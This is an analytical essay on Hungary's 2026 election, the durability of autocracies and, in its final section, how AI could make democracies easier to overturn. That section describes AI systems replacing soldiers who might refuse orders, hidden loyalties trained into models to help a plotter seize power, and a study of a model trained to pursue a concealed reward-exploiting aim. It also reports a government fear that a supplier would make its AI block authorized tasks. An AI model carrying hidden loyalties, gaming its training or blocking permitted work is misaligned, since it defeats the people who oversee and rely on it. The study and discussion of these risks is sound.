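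The media and public money affected campaigns more directly. In 2018, friendly owners gave more than 400 outlets to a pro-government foundation. By 2026, pro-government outlets made up over 80 percent of traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint project of Hungarian civil society groups. The government paid for information campaigns that repeated Fidesz's messages, and parliament abolished limits on campaign spending in 2025. The observers don't estimate how many votes any of this won for Fidesz.

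Most of these advantages differ from the tilt in Luo and Przeworski's model, which keeps an incumbent in office even when voters want him out. A friendly broadcaster helps a government only while viewers believe what it airs. Political Capital argues that Orbán's system rested on continually showing that most of society supported it. If so, much of what Fidesz built increased the support it had but could not replace support it lost.

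### An electoral law that rewards the largest party

The 2011 electoral law is the only step whose effect on seats is easy to calculate. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, of which 106 go to the winners of single districts and 93 to party lists. It also abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition parties could unite behind their strongest candidate.

The law adds some district votes to the parties' list totals. It counts votes for losing candidates, as some other countries do, but also the votes a winner didn't need. If candidates A, B and C get 20,000, 15,000 and 5,000 votes, A wins the seat, and B's and C's parties add 15,000 and 5,000 votes to their lists. A's party adds 4,999, the number of votes A could have done without and still won. 4liberty.eu's *Changing Currents* (2026) notes that this strengthens the winner and can help produce a two-thirds majority.

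| Election and party | Share of the list vote | Seats | Share of seats | Share of seats divided by share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | 1.29 |
| 2014, Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 1.49 |
| 2018, Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 1.36 |
| 2022, Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | 1.25 |
| 2026, Fidesz | 38.6% | 52 of 199 | 26.1% | 0.68 |
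| 2026, Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% | 1.33 |

Fidesz's vote share fell by almost 8 points between 2010 and 2014, but its share of seats stayed nearly the same. In 2014 it won 96 of the 106 districts with less than half the vote, against a divided opposition. In both 2014 and 2018 it won exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority, so with one seat fewer it could not have amended the constitution alone.

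But the advantage in the last column fell after 2014, probably in part because the opposition became less divided, and in 2026 it went to the opposition. If the law had divided the seats among the three parties that entered parliament in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109. The law gave it 32 more, which gave it the power to rewrite the constitution.

An analyst could have seen this possibility in advance by swapping the two main parties' vote shares and recalculating the seats. A rule that rewards whichever party comes first doesn't in itself favour the government, but it is dangerous when other advantages keep one party first. District boundaries, however, can favour one party wherever it finishes. In 2024 Fidesz redrew more than a third of the districts, and Budapest lost seats to the county around it. Tisza still won more seats with 53 percent of the vote than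 Fidesz had won with 54 percent, so any bias in the new map was small compared with the bonus for winning.

### How Fidesz lost

The table shows the final figures for 12 April 2026. Election-night reports, such as PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), gave Tisza 138 seats and Fidesz 55. Final turnout was a record 79.56 percent.

Observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found "no level playing field" in the election, because the ruling party misused public office and resources and most of the media favoured it (*Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, 2026). The National Election Commission members chosen by Fidesz regularly voted as a bloc, and the commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the complaints it received before the election.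 ODIHR also received credible reports of vote buying. But candidates could campaign freely, and the observers positively assessed the voting at 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and virtually every count they watched.

A united opposition can't be the whole explanation, since six opposition parties had already run together in 2022 and lost by about 20 points. In 2026 the challenger was Tisza, a new party whose leader, Péter Magyar, came from Fidesz circles. He rose to prominence in early 2024, when Hungary's president resigned after pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. Several older opposition parties stood aside for Tisza in the 2026 election, and only five parties submitted national lists, the fewest since 1990.

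Yearly inflation had also passed 25 percent in early 2023, and stagnation followed. Hispán and Political Capital both say these years reduced Fidesz's support. Its control of traditional media didn't make up for this, partly because much of the campaign took place online. Political Capital found that Fidesz politicians posted twice as often as their rivals but that Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people.

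It is hard to separate votes against backsliding from votes against high prices because Tisza's campaign, according to PISM, blamed rising prices and failing public services on a corrupt and captured state. Tisza may have been partly right. Coppedge found that weakening courts and legislatures tends to increase corruption, and the European Union had withheld billions of euros from Hungary over the rule of law. Harms like these grow as a government removes constraints, so they are the kind of restoring force that is too weak according to premise 3. But the war in Ukraine also raised prices in countries whose courts were intact.

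Orbán congratulated Magyar before officials had counted 80 percent of the votes. Tisza's final lead was 14.6 points, which left little to dispute. If the lead had been half a point, the same election commission would have ruled on the complaints, and nobody knows whether Orbán would have accepted the result.

### Restoring checks with a two-thirds majority

The new government took office in May and has used its majority quickly. It closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics, and suspended the news service of public television and radio (AP 2026). On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office in 2024. It also set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which forced out the court's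 head, Péter Polt. In August parliament elected Baka, the chief justice whom Fidesz had removed, as president.

According to AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026), Magyar argued that he had promised voters he would remove Sulyok and that they had given him a clear mandate. The practical argument for removal is that Hungary's president can send bills to the Constitutional Court, so Sulyok and Polt together could have blocked reform. Impeachment was possible, but the same court would have conducted it.

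Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan lacked due process safeguards and likened the new age limit to the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011. The public had five days to comment. Mediafax's *Ungaria* reports that Sulyok signed the amendment but warned of a "negative precedent". The next party to win two thirds of the seats could dismiss Baka in the same way.

A change matters to the drift argument if it makes the government harder to remove or control. Replacing the president has not done so yet. On 3 November parliament passed a law on state assets within 26 hours, and Baka refused to sign it. Világgazdaság's *Borított az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court then struck down parts of the law for failing to protect minority investors, though it accepted the aim of regaining control of state property. A lawyer points out in Origo's *„Én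 a helyében boldog lennék és sikerélményem lenne* (2026) that the ruling was unanimous and that a judge Tisza had nominated presided. Magyar complained of lobbying by oligarchs.

That is a good sign, but a dispute over investment funds doesn't threaten a government's hold on power. In November the government also proposed abolishing the rule that the Constitutional Court's budget can't be lower than the previous year's, according to Infostart's *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026).

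New term limits are harder to defend. They allow prime ministers eight years in office and members of parliament twelve, and they count past service. Orbán is the only person since 1990 to have governed for more than eight years. The pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet says in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) that the parliamentary limit affects half of the members from Fidesz and the far-right party Mi Hazánk, but nobody from Tisza. That limit first applies at the next general election, due in 2030. Voters can still replace the government, but they will have fewer experienced opposition candidates to choose from. The rule also reduces politicians' chance of returning to office, which is the reason Przeworski gives for leaving peacefully.

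Much of the old system remains. The terms of the National Election Commission's seven elected members run until September 2031 unless parliament changes the law or the members leave early. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* expected Fidesz to keep its local organisations and its influence in parts of the media and the economy. The electoral law is also still in force and now favours Tisza because it is the largest party.

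Magyar has promised a new constitution and a new electoral law by 2030, according to Sputnik's *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026). TASS's *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution* reports a public consultation until 15 January and a planned referendum in 2027. Both outlets are Russian state media, but they are reporting Magyar's own public announcements. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, scheduled its opinion on Sulyok's removal for 11–12 December, according to Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026). The electoral law will test Tisza's intentions better than any of the dismissals, because Tisza would lose seats under a more proportional law.

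### Poland, Turkey and Venezuela

In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) won a majority in 2015 and took control of the Constitutional Tribunal, but it never had enough seats to change the constitution. In 2023 it came first again, with 35 percent of the vote, but lost power to a coalition of its opponents. The coalition has 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house, short of the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, vetoed some bills and sent others to the Tribunal, including one to reform the council that nominates judges. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also backed, won the presidency in 2025 and has continued to veto government bills.

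PiS therefore entrenched itself less than Fidesz did, but its opponents have found the damage harder to repair, largely because they won a smaller majority than Tisza did. Poland's government has to bargain or wait, while Hungary's can remove an obstacle within weeks. But removing obstacles this way also leaves less to stop Tisza if it starts to tilt elections itself.

In Turkey, the government's side acted against a rival before the election. Ekrem İmamoğlu, who had won the Istanbul rerun, was re-elected mayor in 2024. In March 2025, his university annulled his degree, which a presidential candidate must have, and a few days later a court jailed him. His party nominated him for president anyway. That November, prosecutors asked for a sentence of more than 2,000 years, and the court set his trial to start in March 2026. Under these conditions, an honest count on election day may not be enough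 to remove President Erdoğan.

In Venezuela, the government acted both before and after the presidential election of July 2024. The authorities barred the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so Edmundo González ran in her place. The electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which gave González about two thirds of the vote. The army kept supporting Maduro, and González went into exile. When American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

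Orbán's opponents had two protections that İmamoğlu and González lacked. The leading challenger, Magyar, could run, and officials counted the votes honestly. Hungary's membership in the European Union probably helped Magyar run. Hungarian authorities asked the European Parliament to lift the immunity he held as one of its members, and it refused in October 2025. Poland's opposition had both protections too, and Poland is also in the EU.

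Leaders also differ in what they expect to lose if they leave office. The United States had indicted Maduro on drug charges in 2020, so he risked prison if he gave up power, while Orbán could expect to lead the opposition. That difference could shrink. In December 2026 Hungarian prosecutors reopened a fraud case connected with Orbán's son-in-law, according to Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026). Even justified prosecutions may make the next leader more reluctant to concede. Four countries are too few to separate these explanations from one another, especially since the countries also differ in wealth, oil and the role of the army.

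### How much one defeat can refute

Hungary is a counterexample to the claim that a government always wins once it has tilted elections far enough in its favor. Fidesz added to its advantages for 16 years, with few effective constraints at home, and voters still removed it in an ordinary election. Anyone who defends the claim by saying that Fidesz never tilted elections far enough has to specify, before the next election, how far is enough.

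The defeat is weak evidence of how often such governments lose. If twenty governments with a similar advantage each held an election, and each had only a 5 percent chance of losing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one lost, and that defeat would get the most attention. Fidesz lost one of the four elections held under its 2011 law, which is compatible with a true chance of defeat anywhere from below 1 percent to about 81 percent, even if we treat the elections as independent. Its three victories also don't show that the tilt in its favor decided the result, since it won a majority of the votes in 2022.

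In version 3 of the drift argument, shocks push democracies past a threshold. Shocks can also hit entrenched governments. In Hungary, high inflation helped bring down a government that had removed most of the constraints on it. If this is common, economic crises make returns to democracy more frequent as well as falls from it, and counting only the democracies they destroy overstates their contribution to drift.

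Under the minimal definition, Hungary may never have stopped being a democracy, because its government lost the 2026 election and left office. By V-Dem's measure, Hungary did stop being a democracy and may now be becoming one again. If its score also returns to its level before the decline, Hungary will be a clear exception to the pattern that declines lasting more than ten years don't fully reverse.

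## Checking whether autocracies correct themselves

Hungary's voters could remove Orbán because he still allowed contested elections and an honest count. Most autocracies don't let voters remove their rulers this way, and premise 4 of the drift argument is that autocracies return to democracy less readily than democracies become autocracies. Whether autocracies can correct their mistakes is a separate question, though people who defend this premise often add that they can't. An autocracy can drop a disastrous policy and remain an autocracy, or collapse without having corrected anything.

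China's Great Leap Forward shows the difference. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Tens of millions of people died in the famine. The Communist Party reversed much of the policy in the early 1960s, and it still governs today.

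### Why rulers hear too little bad news

Suppose a district official whose harvest has failed loses 5 if he reports it. If he hides it, an inspector has a 30 percent chance of finding out, and then the official loses 10. He loses only 3 on average by hiding it, so he hides it. If one district in five has a failed harvest and every official reasons this way, the ruler learns of failures in 6 percent of districts instead of 20 percent.

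The ruler could fix this by doubling the penalty for concealment or cutting the penalty for an honest report to 2. But a ruler who fears rivals may treat a bad report as an attack on him, as Mao did with Peng, and then nobody believes a promise of leniency.

Some autocracies get around the problem by asking citizens directly. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third responded. Counties were considerably more likely to respond when the request threatened collective protest or a complaint to higher officials. This is good evidence that local officials react to pressure, but it doesn't show that national leaders learn from complaints.

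The government also learns about problems from private complaints, but other citizens don't learn how many people have the same complaint. In terms of Fearon's model, the ruler gets the information and the citizens still can't coordinate. An autocracy that is good at correcting policy may therefore be harder to end.

### How a leader outgrows his allies

A dictator's most dangerous opponents are usually the people he governs with. In Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

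*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models the relationship between a dictator and his allies. The dictator can take power from his allies, for example by putting a relative in command of a guard unit. They can deter him only by threatening a coup, and they can't be sure what he is doing. If he attempts a power grab in one year out of four, and their information is right 80 percent of the time, a warning of a power grab is correct only 57 percent of the time. Coups are too risky to launch at every warning, so the allies let some attempts pass.

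Each time a leader succeeds in taking more power, a later coup by his allies becomes less likely to work. Suppose a leader makes one attempt a year, and the chance that a coup removes him is 30 percent in the first year, then 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, after which he is too strong for his allies to remove. Of 100 such leaders, 30 fall in the first year and only about 4 in the fifth, while 32 survive all five. Svolik calls dictatorships "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten a coup and "established" once they can't. The falling risk of a coup helps explain why some dictators last a few days and others almost 50 years.

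The model describes the same kind of compounding as premise 2, except that the dictator's allies, rather than the voters, lose power. This compounding isn't inevitable. According to research on China's leadership changes since Mao, summarized in Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy, Part I*, an old guard with its own networks can constrain a leader if its members trust one another and coordinate.

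Personalization has nevertheless become more common. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) classifies the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a regime as personalist if one man, civilian or military, controls policy and appointments. The share of personalist regimes rose steadily until they rivalled dominant-party regimes as the most common form of autocracy.

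### Rules that bind a leader

Some dictators accept limits on their power. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng (2020) studies 46 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010 and argues that rules constrain a leader only if they give other elites real access to the state. Giving a rival a powerful cabinet post can do this, as can a rule that names the successor, but a party or legislature that exists only on paper can't. She finds that leaders who start out weak face fewer coup attempts and stay in office longer if they adopt such rules. Regimes with these rules are also more likely to hand over power peacefully.

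The finding about tenure compares weak leaders only with other weak leaders. A leader with a loyal army may last just as long without any rules, so the finding doesn't show that constrained dictators outlast unconstrained ones in general.

These institutions correct one problem of autocracy, a leader who can't be controlled or replaced, which helps autocracy survive. Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly argue that governing institutions make dictatorships more stable. But *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2011), which covers 108 countries from 1946 to 2002, finds that while legislatures stabilize dictators, parties can destabilize them. A party can protect the old elite's interests after a transition, so the elite has less to fear from democracy.

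### How autocracies end

A dictator's fall has three possible outcomes. When assassins killed Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over and the regime continued. When the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, clerics established a different autocracy. When Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, members of his own elite helped move the country toward democracy, though a later president suspended parliament in 2021.

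Geddes and colleagues find that about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and that another autocracy replaced more than half of the regimes that ended. So fewer than one in four leadership changes led to democracy.

Democracy followed less than one time in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion ended a regime, but almost three times in four when the regime lost an election or insiders changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues don't control for other differences between these countries, so force may not be why democracy followed less often. It is probably part of the reason, because leaders have very different reasons to negotiate in the two cases.

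| Type of regime | Share that ended by force | Leaders who avoided exile, prison and death if another autocracy followed | The same if democracy followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | Over 80% | 16% | 36% |
| Dominant party | Over 60% | 36% | 80% |
| Military | Under half | 37% | 63% |

A personalist ruler has no army or party that could enforce a promise of safety, so he has more reason to fight to the end than a general, who can go back to the barracks, or a party boss, who can run for parliament. Personalist regimes were also the least likely to give way to democracy, though about half of those that ended after 1990 did.

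*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) has the longest record that separates coups from other ways regimes end, but it covers democracies as well as autocracies. It identifies more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016. The two most common endings were coups and changes guided by the government itself. The second group includes both dictators who liberalize and elected presidents who seize power.

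Estimates of how long autocracies last depend on what counts as an ending. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime of 54 years. Djuve and colleagues divide the same years at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, which gives three regimes averaging 18 years. The drift argument is about countries rather than single regimes, so the relevant length is how long a country stays autocratic before it becomes a democracy. The median is 28 years by one common measure, twice the 14 years for a single regime in Geddes and colleagues' data.

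### When the dictator dies

A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that personalist leaders who have been in power for about 20 years leave office mainly by dying.

A dictator's death in office rarely brings down the regime. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when leaders left in other ways. Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6 percent of the years in which a leader died in office, compared with 32 percent when leaders left in other ways.

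This comparison exaggerates how much a natural death protects a regime. Many dictators who leave office in other ways do so because someone is trying to overthrow the regime, while those who die naturally in office have usually already defeated their rivals. One year is also a short test period. Spain's dictatorship was still in place a year after Francisco Franco's death in November 1975, but it gave way to a free election in June 1977.

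In another study, Treisman finds that higher income makes a democratic breakthrough more likely only after the dictator has left office. He suggests that leaders who favour reform either democratize or lose power quickly, so those who last are rarely reformers. On this account, decades of growth help a dictator stay in power but make his country more likely to democratize once he is gone.

### Elites who concede elections

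In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites choose democracy because they can't otherwise make a believable promise to keep sharing income. The poor want a larger share but can threaten revolution only occasionally, for example in an economic crisis. The rich can offer money during the crisis, but both sides know the rich may stop paying once it passes. Paine describes this commitment problem as a core premise of the standard models of political transition.

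Suppose a revolution is worth 40 to the poor, the rich can pay them up to 10 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. A payment of 10 every year would be worth 100. But if the poor can threaten revolution in only one year in ten, they expect payment only in those years, so the promise is worth 19 and they revolt. If the rich instead grant elections and voters then secure a transfer of 5 every year, the poor accept because those transfers are worth 50, more than a revolution.

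A more frequent threat can make democracy less necessary. If the poor could threaten revolution every other year, the promise would be worth 55, and the rich could prevent a revolution without holding elections. The theory therefore predicts democratization when the threat is serious but temporary.

This would come closest to self-correction, because the injustice of the old system would create the pressure that ends it. There is little historical evidence for the theory, however. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) finds that unrest preceded at least three quarters of democratizations but that the full theory fits only about 5 percent of them. In many of the others, the protesters overthrew the elite before it conceded anything, or had no interest in redistribution. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest fit, since the white elite had reason to fear revolution and the agreement explicitly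 included redistribution.

### Rulers who make mistakes

Treisman started with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization. He removed 46 that didn't match any identifiable democratic reform. For each of the remaining 270, he wrote a summary from historical sources and rated how confident he was that a mistake by the ruler contributed to the outcome. He defined a mistake as choosing an action when another feasible one had a better expected result, based on the real probabilities rather than the ruler's beliefs.

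On average across the eight definitions, rulers' mistakes probably contributed to 74 percent of democratizations. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent, and in 3 percent they lost power without a clear mistake. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* gives Ecuador in the 1930s as an example of a fall that the ruler could hardly have prevented. The Depression wrecked the economy, and strikes forced the president out.

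The table lists the six most common mistakes. One episode can include several.

| Mistake | Share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner groomed a son whom the army distrusted and left disloyal officers in command of troops |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% | The shooting of several students and a professor set off national protests in Bangladesh in 1990 |
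| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Chile's Augusto Pinochet held a vote on his rule that he was certain he would win |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falklands and assumed that Britain wouldn't fight |
| Dividing the civilian elite | 15% | Kenya's Daniel arap Moi passed over his party's senior figures when he chose a successor |

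Some rulers also concede too much. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reinvigorate the Communist Party and started reforms he couldn't control. Others pick the wrong successor, as Franco did when he chose Juan Carlos to preserve his system.

A research assistant independently coded 14 episodes and classified 12 of them as democratization by mistake, the same number as Treisman. The matching count supports the coding's reliability but doesn't address its main weakness, hindsight. Treisman counts a coup as the result of a mistake if a little more surveillance or attention to the officers' grievances could have prevented it. Few coups seem likely to fail that test, which may be why so few falls count as unavoidable.

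He also studied only cases in which democracy followed. If dictators who stayed in power alienated their generals and shot protesters just as often, we would learn little from these mistakes about why others fell. Treisman acknowledges that he can't make general causal claims. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that most rulers who lost power when their countries became democracies had been trying to keep it.

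### Why revolts surprise everyone

Rulers make some of these mistakes because they can't tell how much support they have. Under a repressive government, people hide what they think. In *Now Out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) uses this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before he will join, and nobody knows anyone else's threshold.

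A small change in one person's willingness to protest can start a revolution. Suppose a country has ten citizens. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the rest need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others. Only one person protests, and the government looks secure. If one of the two citizens who needed two others becomes slightly angrier and needs only one, he joins the first protester. There are then enough protesters for the third citizen to join, then the fourth, and so on until all ten are protesting.

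A secret police force that reports one protester in both cases is accurate but misses the danger. Calm streets are therefore weak evidence that an autocracy is durable. Hidden opposition also makes elections dangerous to a ruler, because the results show people how many others oppose him. Leading Communists in Poland were astonished by how badly they lost the 1989 election.

Kuran's theory is much better at explaining revolts afterwards than at predicting them, because nobody can measure the thresholds in advance. It also explains only why a regime can fall suddenly, not whether a democracy will replace it. The Shah was overthrown in the same way, but Iran did not become a democracy.

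### Whether autocracies have become more durable

The evidence up to 2026 is mixed. Uhlig and colleagues find that strongly autocratic countries stayed near one position on their map longest between 1960 and 1990, up to twice as long as in earlier decades. That stability has weakened since. But the study leaves out any stay that hadn't ended by the last year of the record. This removes some of the most durable regimes and affects recent decades most, so the method may explain part of the weakening.

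V-Dem's counts show autocracies becoming harsher. According to *State of the world 2023*, the number of closed autocracies, which hold no real multiparty elections for national office, rose from 22 in 2012 to 33 in 2023. Electoral autocracies fell from 65 to 55, partly because some of them became closed. The total went from 87 to 88, and V-Dem's count for the end of 2025 is 92. These figures don't measure how long autocracies last, because the total can rise when more democracies become autocracies, even if autocracies are also ending sooner.

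Long-entrenched rulers have continued to fall. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 after her security forces had killed hundreds of protesters. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed that December, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive. In Venezuela, Maduro's capture removed him but left his vice-president in charge. To know whether entrenched rulers have become more or less vulnerable, an analyst would need a yearly exit rate for all autocracies.

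### Whether "self-correction" is the right word

Autocracies would correct themselves, as a thermostat corrects the temperature, only if something pushed them harder toward democracy the more autocratic they became. A dictator's death doesn't do this, because mild and harsh dictators both die, and the regime usually survives. Succession within a ruling party replaces the leader but can make the regime last longer.

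The best candidate for a self-correcting mechanism is the ruler's own mistakes. A ruler who has frightened his advisers into silence and removed every rival should make more of them, so extreme personal power could undermine itself. Treisman thinks this is plausible but hasn't tested it. Even if it is true, the mistakes may only lead to one dictator replacing another, because personalist regimes mostly end by force and are the least likely to give way to democracy. Most of these regimes therefore don't correct themselves when they fall, and the drift argument is right that autocracies lack a reliable mechanism for returning to democracy.

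That doesn't establish premise 4, which depends on how often autocracies become democracies, whether or not anyone intended it. In Archigos, a separate data set on political leaders that Geddes and colleagues compare with their own, dictators lost power after about seven years on average. If a little over one leadership change in five brings democracy, an autocratic period lasts roughly 30 years, and about 3 percent of autocracies become democratic each year. Przeworski and Limongi's figure for 1950 to 1990 was about 2 percent. Neither figure is clearly lower than the rate at which democracies fell in those decades, so accidental exits from autocracy have been frequent enough to keep most countries from becoming permanent autocracies.

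A return rate that depends on rulers' mistakes could still drop quickly if rulers stopped making them. Suppose 2 percent of autocracies become democratic each year, and 74 percent of those transitions require a mistake by the ruler. If better information, from AI or any other source, lets rulers avoid half of these mistakes, the rate drops to about 1.3 percent. If 1.5 percent of democracies become autocracies each year, the long-run share of democracies then drops from 57 percent to 46 percent, even though democracies are no more fragile than before.

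## Judging whether AI makes democracies easier to overturn

AI that helped dictators avoid mistakes would make autocracies last longer. AI might also make democracies fall more often, by replacing the people a takeover depends on, weakening citizens' bargaining power, persuading voters or making officials harder to hold to account. The evidence for these mechanisms is a mix of observed (from systems in real use), experimental and only argued (from reasoning about systems that don't exist yet). None of it includes a case in which AI brought down a democracy.

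### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to carry out his orders, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint and allow a handful of people, or even one, to take over an established democracy.

AI could make a democracy easier to overturn most directly by replacing the people whose cooperation a takeover requires. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and always obey the leader, the leader no longer has to win anyone over. Suppose a takeover needs 20 commanders, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. Replacing 17 of them with AI systems that always obey raises that chance to about 73 percent, because only three people could still refuse.

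Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. An executive at an AI company might get a system trained to behave normally until it had a chance to help him take power. If the company then used that system to build its successors, the loyalty could pass to them, and an army might deploy them without knowing about the loyalty. Finally, if a few people had sole access to the most capable systems, they could use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers while their opponents had nothing comparable.

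People can refuse orders, and soldiers' reluctance may have helped defeat martial law in South Korea. The claim that AI will end this power to refuse rests on argument alone, because armies and ministries still depend on people. The concern that AI could have hidden loyalties has some experimental support. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. So developers can conceal an aim in a model, and auditors can find at least some such aims if the company gives them enough access. But the aim in this test was to exploit flaws in the scoring used during training, which is very different from loyalty to a plotter.

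AI systems might also refuse more reliably than soldiers do. If one officer is reluctant, a plotter can look for another, but copies of the same AI system would usually all give the same answer. Whether they would stop a plot therefore depends on which orders the developers trained them to refuse, and whether anyone can secretly change that.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties and protect the systems from tampering. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the best systems, governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no one person to command enough military AI to take over. But a system can't refuse to help with a coup unless it can recognise one. A system that obeyed every presidential order would have helped President Yoon on the night of his decree.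 Training it to refuse every emergency order wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then be useless in a war.

### A supplier that refused

In 2026 the United States government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over who decides what a military AI system may refuse to do. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces the dispute to contract negotiations. Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

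Two courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block authorized tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

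Nobody in this dispute was accused of planning a coup, but the dispute is real-world evidence about one of the proposed safeguards. A supplier's refusal restrains a government only if the government can't easily punish the supplier or buy from another. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government but not a company. Legislation would address both problems. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar point about surveillance, writing that Congress has left Americans "reliant on the whims of private companies" by not passing privacy safeguards. A rule against helping with coups would likewise be harder to get around if the law required it of every supplier.

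### Citizens whose work no longer matters

Rulers have also shared power because they needed what citizens could provide. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on how democracies arose and finds that rulers needed soldiers for mass armies, educated workers, and taxes to pay for wars. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. If machines can fight and do most of the work, rulers have less reason to share power.

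In Garfinkel's version of this argument, a human elite still decides whether to tolerate democracy. Automation would make strikes and draft resistance pointless, and machines might suppress protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large population without work would depend on welfare and might vote for radical redistribution. Even moderate redistribution, such as paying for public schools, would no longer benefit elites by making workers more productive.

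*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if no elite wants to end democracy. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function, and each firm or ministry that replaces people with cheaper and better AI weakens that dependence a little. For instance, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has reason to put their interests ahead of its voters', and the companies can use their wealth to push for further automation. Eventually even rich and powerful people could lose control. Unlike Garfinkel's version, which leads to dictatorship, this one could leave elections in place while they decide less and less, so the country would still count as a democracy under the minimal definition.

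A defeated government leaves office when αy + δps ≥ (1 − α)qs, and automation could change whether this condition holds. With y = s = 1, p = 0.4, q = 0.8, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 0.56, so the government leaves. If loyal machines make it certain to win a fight (q = 1), the right side rises to 0.70 and it stays. It also stays if q remains 0.8 but machines keep the economy running through strikes and unrest, so that a fight destroys 20 percent of incomes and of the value of office (α = 0.2) instead of 30 percent. The left side then falls to 0.56 and the right side rises to 0.64.

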